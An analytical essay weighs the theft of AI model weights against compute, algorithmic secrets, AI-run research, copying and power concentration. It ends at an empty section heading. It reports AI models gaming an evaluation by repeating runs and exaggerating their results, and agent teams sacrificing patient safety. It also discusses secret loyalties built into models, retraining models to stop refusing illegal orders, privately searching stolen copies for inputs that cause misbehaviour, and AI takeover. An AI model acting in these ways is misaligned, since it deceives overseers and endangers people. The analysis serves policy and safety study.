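David Teece's 1986 economics paper "Profiting from Technological Innovation" tries to explain why inventors often earn less from their inventions than the companies that copy them. It starts with how hard the invention is to imitate, which depends on the law and the technology itself. If imitation is hard, the inventor has time to find factories and distributors. If imitation is easy, many firms can offer the same thing, and most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service.

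One of Teece's examples was the CT scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI developed it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield later shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. The scanner was complicated, so hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI had little experience of providing. Competitors such as General Electric already provided both for other medical equipment. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

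Published or leaked weights are about as easy to copy as an invention can be. Once Moonshot had published K3, any company with enough suitable chips could earn money from it. Teece distinguished generic assets, which suit many purposes, from specialized ones, which a firm has to tailor to the innovation, and thought the specialized ones gave their owners more leverage. Nvidia's processors are generic because they can run anyone's model, but their owners still have leverage because there aren't enough of them. That leverage would shrink if supply caught up with demand.

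The leading American developers are well ahead in chips and staff. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It estimates that a junior researcher typically earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Training data is a weaker barrier, although Epoch AI expects that imitators will still need their own reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices.

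Teece was writing about profit, and his argument applies only partly to political power. An intelligence service that wants to break into foreign networks doesn't need customers. The view that power lies in chips is reassuring only if the likely thieves are short of them. General Electric did better than EMI because it already had what hospitals needed, and a thief with more chips than its victim could likewise get more out of the weights.

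### Secrets about how to train

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series "Situational Awareness" that algorithmic secrets mattered more than the weights of that time, because those models would soon be obsolete while the methods would be used to build their successors. He thought stealing the secrets could be worth as much to China as having ten times as many chips, or more. He expected crucial breakthroughs to leak within a year or two unless developers greatly improved their security.

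Better methods can substitute for chips because they let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by how much compute these methods save. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that the compute required for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or roughly a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about two years.

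Aschenbrenner's estimate therefore implies that a thief would gain about two years' worth of methods. That looks high in hindsight, given the average seven-month gap between Chinese and American models, but distillation may have hidden part of the difference in methods.

RAND's new study explains why such secrets are harder to keep than weights. A developer can hold its weights on a limited number of guarded servers, but its insights are spread across the company, where someone can pass one on in conversation or see one on a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. The experts they consulted rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures, as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker. These ratings are judgments rather than counts of thefts, but they fit the Ding case, in which an employee copied documents.

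The study's main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The first two of its five security levels require little more than good industry practice. The top two might involve shielded buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, such measures would probably hurt productivity more than comparable protection for weights, because they restrict how people work every day. A developer that protects its secrets this way would therefore slow the research that keeps it ahead.

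Developers can't protect their insights if they leave the weights exposed, because weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat suitable protection for the weights as a precondition for protecting the insights.

Competitors also work out many methods without stealing anything. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several other developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first such model. Stolen secrets also lose value over time, although a useful method can outlast the model it was first used in.

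### Algorithms drive growth, but chips may decide who leads

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main cause of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Some of the evidence in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, reportedly had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, at about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the improvement must therefore have come after pretraining. This doesn't show how much was due to algorithms and how much to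 chips, because reinforcement learning also uses compute.

Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train is stronger evidence. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the strongest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

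Five months before Kaplan's article, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He cited China's limited capacity to make its own chips and the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more compute. He wrote that distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it or past it. His main recommendation was to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling.

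The two Anthropic executives seem to disagree about what matters, but they are answering different questions. Researchers often combine chips and methods into a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of methods

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, neither adds any chips, and both adopt the same new methods, which triple efficiency every year. All the growth then comes from algorithms, as Kaplan says, but the leader's whole advantage comes from chips, as Amodei says. The follower can reduce that advantage only by finding or stealing methods that the leader doesn't have. Stealing the leader's own methods only makes the two equally efficient, which leaves the tenfold difference in chips.

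Chips also help a developer find better methods, because researchers need them to test ideas. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced the modern language model, the scaling laws and reasoning models. Some methods also work better at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer made training about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. At the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017, the estimated figure is 91 times. A thief with few chips would not get the full benefit of such methods.

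Better methods weaken the case for relying on chips in one respect. Which side leads depends on their relative number of chips, but reaching a particular dangerous ability takes a fixed level of effective compute. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A chip embargo may therefore stop a rival from leading but still allow it to eventually build models as dangerous as the worst of today's.

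### If the stolen model can do research

If a model can do AI research, its weights file contains some of the capacity to make its successor, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. Skilled human researchers are scarce and have to be recruited, but a thief can run as many copies of the stolen model as its chips allow. Those copies can write code, propose ideas, run experiments and help train a better model, which can then do the same work better. The stolen file therefore raises both the thief's current level of ability and its rate of improvement.

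Aschenbrenner's claim that secrets mattered more than weights was about the models of 2024. He most feared that China would steal a later model that could automate AI research, just before such models set off rapid self-improvement. China could then start the same process itself, even from far behind.

There is now evidence that models speed up research considerably. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its researchers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the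 assumptions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. The company said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster, which shows how much it values its algorithmic secrets.

Others doubt that AI explains so much of the increase. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the speed of OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still weak at the time. Anthropic may simply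 have had the same boost a year later.

Tadepalli's model of research also helps in estimating what a thief would gain. It comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and makes the rate of software progress proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose the thief and the victim have equally good human staff, but the thief has a tenth of the compute for research. Suppose also that the victim's model makes its staff ten times as productive, a rough figure that Cotra infers for Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Without the model, the thief has a tenth of the victim's effective labor and a tenth of its compute, so it progresses at a tenth of the victim's pace. With the model, the thief's effective labor equals the victim's, and its pace rises to 0.1^0.45, or 35 percent, of the victim's. The theft makes the thief's research three and a half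 times as fast, but the victim's lead still grows.

The result depends heavily on how much compute matters relative to labor:

| Exponent on compute (labor has the rest) | Thief's pace without the model | Thief's pace with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% of the victim's | 63% |
| 0.45 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 16% |

These figures overstate the thief's gain if it lacks the additional chips to run the model for all its staff, or if it already had a useful model. If an open model already made its staff five times as productive, the thief's pace before the theft would be 24 percent of the victim's in the middle case, and stealing the better model would raise it only to 35 percent.

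### Epoch AI's test of automated research

The thief's position would be quite different if a model could do research without skilled people to direct it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a direct test of this. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining that would beat a strong existing method.

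Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a model only one score per attempt. The new method, described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), also lets the model learn from written feedback, such as the error messages from a program that failed to run.

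Neither model came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Epoch AI cut the figure to 15 percent after adjusting for this. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 recovered 2 percent of the gain, according to the full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), and Owen and Bye treat this as no improvement in their summary. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would produce better scores, and they exaggerated the results in their write-ups, which a thief without experts might not have noticed.

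Newer models whose training data probably included the human method also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method. Fable 5.1 began implementing it but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

Epoch AI tested only one kind of invention with a modest amount of compute, so other research problems might have suited the models better. The test also measured what models can do alone, whereas METR studied a company full of experts who use them. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that a stolen model is worth much more to a thief who already employs good AI researchers than to one who hopes to do without them. The Chinese developers that people worry about most employ such researchers, so Epoch AI's result is only somewhat reassuring.

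Other evidence from 2026 shows models doing parts of the job better than the whole. In July OpenAI said that Sol had carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, after a brief prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol chose training settings and chips and ran the training script, which is engineering more than invention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that agents make progress where success is easy to check, but its two case studies of more open-ended research were less encouraging. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

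These limits may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### What would decide between them

Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that experiments are the best way to find out how much AI researchers would accelerate progress. One experiment could test the stolen-researcher objection. Comparable teams would work on the same research problems, using either a frontier model or the best open one, and some would have only a tenth of the compute. If teams with the frontier model kept most of their speed with a tenth of the compute, much of the ability to train successors would come from the weights. If their speed fell almost in proportion to their compute, chips would be the better foundation for power. Some teams should consist only of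 models, to show whether a thief needs skilled staff.

Developers could also provide part of the answer by publishing how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI and how a company allocates its compute. If companies keep moving compute into experiments as AI labor becomes more plentiful, that would suggest they are short of chips rather than researchers.

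## The view that copying multiplies the power of whoever holds the weights

A developer with a first-rate AI worker can add another by loading the same weights onto more chips. It doesn't have to find a candidate, outbid other employers or wait for a newcomer to learn the job, as it would when hiring a first-rate engineer, and it can give every copy the same instructions. A thief can take the weights because they can be copied, but some people think copying helps the holder more. A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies.

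### How many workers the training chips could run

The chips that trained a model can run a great many copies of it, and a rough calculation gives the number. Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens of training text. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a total, which makes about 2N operations. During training, the software also has to work out how to shift each weight, which takes about 4N more. So

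training ≈ 6ND operations

running ≈ 2N operations per token

and in the time it took to train the model, the same chips could generate

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens

The size of the model cancels out. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, but this reduces the compute for training and for generating text by the same factor. Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and training takes 100 days. The same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 450 billion a day. If an AI worker needs a million tokens a day to think and write, the chips could run 450,000 workers.

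The million tokens are a guess, and the answer depends heavily on them. Chips also tend to do less useful work when they generate text than when they train. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. The right-hand column of this table assumes that they are a third as efficient:

| Tokens per worker per day | Workers, at training efficiency | Workers, at a third of it |
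|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 million | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| 3.5 million | 130,000 | 43,000 |
| 10 million | 45,000 | 15,000 |

The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning. If that stage takes as much compute as pretraining and the developer fits both into the 100 days, it needs twice as many chips, which could run 900,000 workers. If the developer instead runs the second stage on the same chips for another 100 days, the number stays at 450,000. The true number would be lower, because it also takes compute for workers to read text and keep long documents in context. A developer that used all its training chips to run workers would have to stop training its next model.

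However, developers have many more chips than one training run needs. In March 2026, OpenAI's service was handling 20 trillion tokens a day. That would be enough for 20 million such workers if the models had written all of the tokens, but customers sent some of them.

Copies are also cheap for the holder to run. If the training run cost $120 million to $560 million, as estimated earlier for 10²⁶ operations, renting the same chips for another 100 days would cost about $3 to $12 a day for each of the 450,000 workers, and three times that at the lower efficiency. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would cost $15 million at public prices. At that rate, a customer would pay $50 a day for a worker that writes a million tokens daily. The comparison is loose because the models may differ in size, but it suggests that the holder pays much less than a customer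 for the same labor.

Customers who can afford it can also rent copies of the model. But they can't retrain it to suit themselves or use models that the developer keeps for itself, and the developer can cut off their access.

### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation in 2022 and got a far larger number. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined that an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer would arrive around 2036. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that the model would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run:

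10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky noted that this would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces. He thought the number could grow quickly, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

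By the same measure, 450,000 workers over 100 days do only about 120,000 years of work. Karnofsky's figure is so much higher because he assumes that training takes far more compute relative to running the model. His training run is also more than 10,000 times the size of the runs that produced most of the Claude models of 2026. Amodei's figure, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, falls between the two. He expects the chips that train a powerful model around 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

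Karnofsky was writing about the danger that AIs would turn against humanity, and he doubted that spreading them among many companies and governments would help if the AIs cooperated. The arithmetic of copying is the same whether the copies serve their holder's goals or their own. But the view that copying empowers the holder assumes that the holder can control the copies. If it can't, running more of them makes its position worse.

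### A company staffed by copies

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thinks people focus too much on how intelligent AIs will be and too little on the fact that companies can copy them. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he asks what Google could do with a million AI engineers who all had the skills and judgment of its best people. Because a company would pay only once to train such a worker, it could afford to give it expertise in many fields. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

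Patel expects management to change the most. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees and has to rely on filtered reports. Copies of an AI chief executive could replace all of Google's middle managers, read every piece of code and take part in every negotiation, then pass what they learned back to a central model. Patel argues that a firm made of copies wouldn't have an internal principal-agent problem, in which people hired to act for someone else pursue their own aims.

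Patel also observes, following the writer Gwern Branwen, that successful companies fail to take over every industry because they consist of people and so can't copy themselves. A firm made of software could copy itself, and might grow much larger than any company today.

Patel sees two limits. A company that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to judge whether its plans are any good. The principal-agent problem would also get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the firm, and the shareholders, who would know no more than they do now. He also expects intellectual property to become the core of a firm's value once labor is easy to copy. If he is right, weights will become more valuable and more tempting to steal. Patel was only "25% sure" that his essay roughly described how such firms would work.

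### Rulers who no longer need people

In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet government tried to seize power. Members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI workers could remove this kind of check. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and a large workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, resign or warn others. If AI systems could do all their jobs and obeyed one person, that person would need nobody else. Strikes would no longer be effective, and a new ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped in the coup.

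The three don't expect AI systems to obey their leaders blindly by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. They worry that this pressure might fail if a head of state uses existing authority to demand obedient systems, or if such systems are rushed into service during a military crisis. In one of their scenarios, a government trains military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. A plotter also wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

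Suppose that a plot needs the cooperation of 20 officers, each with a 90 percent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the posts are instead held by 20 copies of one model that is also 90 percent likely to obey, and the copies all respond alike, the chance that all 20 obey is 90 percent. Someone with the weights could raise it further by retraining the model until it no longer refused, or by trying out different wordings of the order on a private copy. Trying them out on human officers would risk exposing the plot.

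The leaders of an AI company could also give a model a secret loyalty to themselves. Forethought describes how a chief executive could replace employees with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Those models could pass it on to their own successors, including ones that eventually run weapons. This would be much harder for a customer who only rents the model.

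All of this requires AI that is much more capable than the systems of 2025, and most of it also requires governments or armies to rely on that AI. Copying could also hinder a plotter. If a model reliably refuses illegal orders, all 20 copies will refuse, and the plotter can't look for a more willing officer. The risk therefore depends largely on who decides how the model should behave and whether outsiders can check. Forethought recommends independent audits for hidden loyalties, several suppliers for military AI, and rules that prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Some people also see leaks as a remedy, because a leak ends a small group's exclusive access.

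### What ten thousand agents did

OpenAI showed in September 2026 what a company can do with thousands of AI workers at once. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model, directed by the company's mathematicians, proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up". According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes, the agents took about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

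If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 3.5 million tokens a day. The training chips in the earlier example, which generate 450 billion tokens a day, could have written all 130 billion tokens in about seven hours. No university could put 10,000 mathematicians on one problem for four days. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used these agents either, because OpenAI had kept the model to itself.

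It is harder to say how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI's account doesn't compare the 10,000 agents with a team of 100 or with a single agent that had more time. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and a computer can check whether a finished proof is correct, whereas a business strategy or a military plan has no such test. The dispute over credit leaves it unclear how far the agents built on other people's ideas.

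Adding workers also raises output less than proportionally unless everything else they need grows too. In the model of research that Tadepalli uses, the pace of progress is proportional to labor raised to the power of 0.55, so a company with 100 times as many researchers but no more compute for their experiments would progress about 13 times as fast. This limit would probably be more severe in fields where researchers need laboratories, factories or patients.

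### Teams of copies

Patel's claim that copies would all work for the firm's benefit leaves out what can happen when they divide a job among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because treating 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients costs at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

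The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An owner therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single copy, or even from how the same team behaved on another task.

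Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Each programmer looked after its own part. The teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it. These differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

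The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code. Neither step requires many resources. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The study covered only Anthropic's models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

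A team of AI agents can be more powerful than a single agent even when it is less safe. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites earlier research in which simulated consulting and software firms staffed by agents got more done than single agents but were less aligned. An owner who cared mainly about output might accept the weaker alignment. But the paper also cites evidence that large teams can be wasteful. A single agent often does as well as a team of identical ones, and in 260 controlled comparisons, coordination made agents less accurate on tasks whose steps had to be done in order.

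Their own experiments concern a different situation, in which each agent works for a different person and they all share something scarce. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. When one copy of Claude Opus 5 handled everyone's requests, it achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could message one another, they achieved 30 percent. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent.

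This fits the view fairly well, although it first looks like evidence against the power of copies. Paliskara and colleagues found that the teams did much better with a leader, and in groups of 4 and 8, a leader told to rank jobs by value outperformed the single agent. A company or government that owns all the copies can impose a leader and shared priorities. Many people who each rent a few copies have to negotiate, so the same number of copies may achieve more under one owner.

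### Faults that every copy shares

A company that hires 1,000 engineers gets 1,000 different sets of weaknesses, and one engineer can often catch what another has missed. If three independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of serious errors, all three will miss the same error only 0.1 percent of the time. Three copies of one model with the same blind spots could all miss a serious error 10 percent of the time, the same rate as a single reviewer. In practice, copies fall somewhere in between because chance and different instructions make their answers vary.

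Experiments show that copies of a model can make the same choice even when any one of them would gain by choosing differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 agents based on a GPT model choose between roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, and any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. Two other model families shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

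*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar problem. The agents could send jobs to two places, one with room for six and the other for two. In all 24 trials where they saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger place, so they completed six jobs and left the smaller place idle. An owner who assigned the jobs centrally could avoid this waste. The study also tested using private random numbers, one per agent, to send some of them elsewhere.

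Shared faults are more serious when someone exploits them deliberately. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Forethought warns that if one company's AI designs most of an army's robots, it may reuse the same software throughout, so a few vulnerabilities would be enough to compromise most of the robots. Forethought also imagines officers who all rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters who hacked it could have every copy report at the same moment that a coup had already succeeded.

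An owner can reduce this danger by using several different models, as Forethought recommends for armies. But the owner would then have to train or buy each model and check its loyalty separately, and would lose some of the advantage of copying one excellent model.

Theft makes shared faults more dangerous for the owner. An attacker without the weights has to probe the model through the owner's service, where the owner may notice and block the attempts. With a stolen copy, the attacker can search in private for an input that makes the model misbehave, then use it on every copy the owner runs. A thief with too few chips to run a rival workforce might still have enough to find such an input and sabotage the owner's copies.

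## The view that theft and leaks limit the concentration of power

If a small group can replace soldiers, officials and employees with copies of one model, the main remaining check on its power is anyone else with an equally good model. Some people therefore see a benefit in weak security, because anyone who steals or leaks the weights spreads the power that comes with them, whatever the motive.

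### The steps of the argument

The argument starts from the claim that a small group needs exclusive access to the strongest AI to seize lasting power. Forethought argues that advanced AI would help a plotter design weapons, hack into networks and plan a political campaign, but that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same help, because others could resist. The danger arises when a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects this to become more likely because rising costs will drive developers out of the race and companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI speeds up AI research, those months could amount to a very large difference in ability.

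Theft or a leak ends a group's exclusive access to a model's weights, because nobody can undo the copying. Poor security therefore limits how long any group can be the only one with the best model, so it may act as an unintended check on power.

This view is weak because it assumes that access to the model is what separates the powerful from everyone else. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme case as one in which AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can contest or reverse. They list unequal access to models and unequal access to hardware as separate routes to it. Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. A leak would change none of this, so people who downloaded the model could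 limit its owner's power only as far as their own chips allowed.

### Who has argued it

Hardly anyone defends the view in this form, and most of it is inferred from writing on other subjects. People who write about AI-enabled coups fear exclusive access, but they recommend better security. Advocates of open weights want wide access with the developer's consent. For example, VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* cites a Stanford University policy brief that argued that open models combat market concentration.

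*Hot Take*, a short forum post by Jordan, comes closest to stating this view directly. It argues that securing AI companies could make things worse. At one extreme, anyone could steal any model, so nobody would profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). At the other, theft would be impossible, so whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, and companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race. Each improvement in security moves the world a little toward the second extreme.

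Jordan also sees a problem with this reasoning. Governments could probably steal the leading companies' models already, yet investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model costs C to develop and is worth V to its developer if nobody steals it and v if someone does. With a chance q of theft, developing it pays as long as

(1 − q)V + qv > C

If the model costs $10 billion and is worth $50 billion unstolen but only $5 billion stolen, investors should expect to lose money only when the chance of theft exceeds about 89 percent. If a stolen model is still worth $15 billion, the investment is profitable even when theft is certain. A developer that loses its weights still has its chips, its customers and a head start on the successor, so a stolen model may keep much of its value. Security would have to be extremely weak before it discouraged anyone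 from racing.

Jordan's post deliberately leaves out misuse, and concedes that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger case for security.

### What tight security does inside a company

The view is more persuasive as a warning about the risks of strict security than as a defense of theft. The simplest way to protect weights is to let fewer employees use them. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that this makes it harder for some people to contribute, and that dividing up information leaves fewer people to check the work. According to *Implications of the AI security gap*, researchers under strict security would lose wide access to the newest models and have to wait for approval for many of their experiments. Employees who can't examine a model are also unlikely to notice if it has been made secretly loyal to the chief executive.

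An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose that each person with access to the weights has a 0.5 percent chance per year of passing them to a thief, and that if the company's leaders abuse the model, each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they all act independently:

| People with access | Chance that someone passes on the weights within a year | Chance that someone reports an abuse |
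|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 92% |
| 200 | 63% | Almost 100% |

Cutting access from 200 people to 3 nearly eliminates the risk of theft by insiders. It also means an abuse would probably go unreported.

Governments can narrow access in the same way. Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay from August 2026, describes how the American government had begun to do so. It stopped Anthropic from extending Project Glasswing, a restricted-access program, to more users, and it told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a time. An executive order put the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, in charge of deciding which models raise security concerns. Leicht expects fear of theft, distillation and misuse to produce one restriction after another. Each may be reasonable, but together they could leave the best AI with intelligence agencies and a few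 political appointees. Once important information is classified, those agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions.

### Security that also binds the people in charge

People can observe how a model behaves without being able to copy it, though the table treats access as a single permission. An auditor can question the model and read the records of its use through an interface while the weights stay on a guarded server. Most proposals for combining security with a check on insiders depend on separating these two kinds of access.

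Forethought thinks the most serious threat comes from senior executives, who could demand a version of the model without safeguards or have a secret loyalty built into it. Forethought therefore wants security that holds even against them. A company could require several people to approve any use of an unrestricted model, log everything the model does, and give different teams control of different stages of development. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store the fingerprint in several places. Many of these measures would also hinder outside thieves.

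Forethought would also share the model's abilities, to a degree that depends on the danger:

- Help with strategy should usually go to the public, or at least to employees, auditors and all political parties.
- Hacking ability should go first to the people who defend critical systems, while several parties monitor its use.
- Auditors and employees should have access to the AI that does AI research, so that they can look for secret loyalties.
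- Military abilities should stay restricted, but more than one government body should oversee them.

Having several developers also helps, because each one's models can monitor the others'. If a government merged them into a single project, it would have no competitors pushing it to share, and nobody outside would know enough to audit it. Forethought acknowledges that a single project might be easier to defend against foreign spies and might ease the race between companies, but advises against one unless other risks make it necessary.

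Leicht looks for similar checks within government, calling for legislation, a role for civilian agencies, outside evaluators who are better at testing models than the intelligence agencies are, and protection for whistleblowers. Leicht admits a determined government could get around all of this. Forethought says much the same about a determined leader, but argues that many people seize power only when an easy opportunity comes up.

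Theft's main advantage as a check on power is that it needs no one's permission. A leader who can dismiss an auditor still can't take back a stolen copy. However, the developer's critics can't choose who steals the weights.

### A theft that makes two holders

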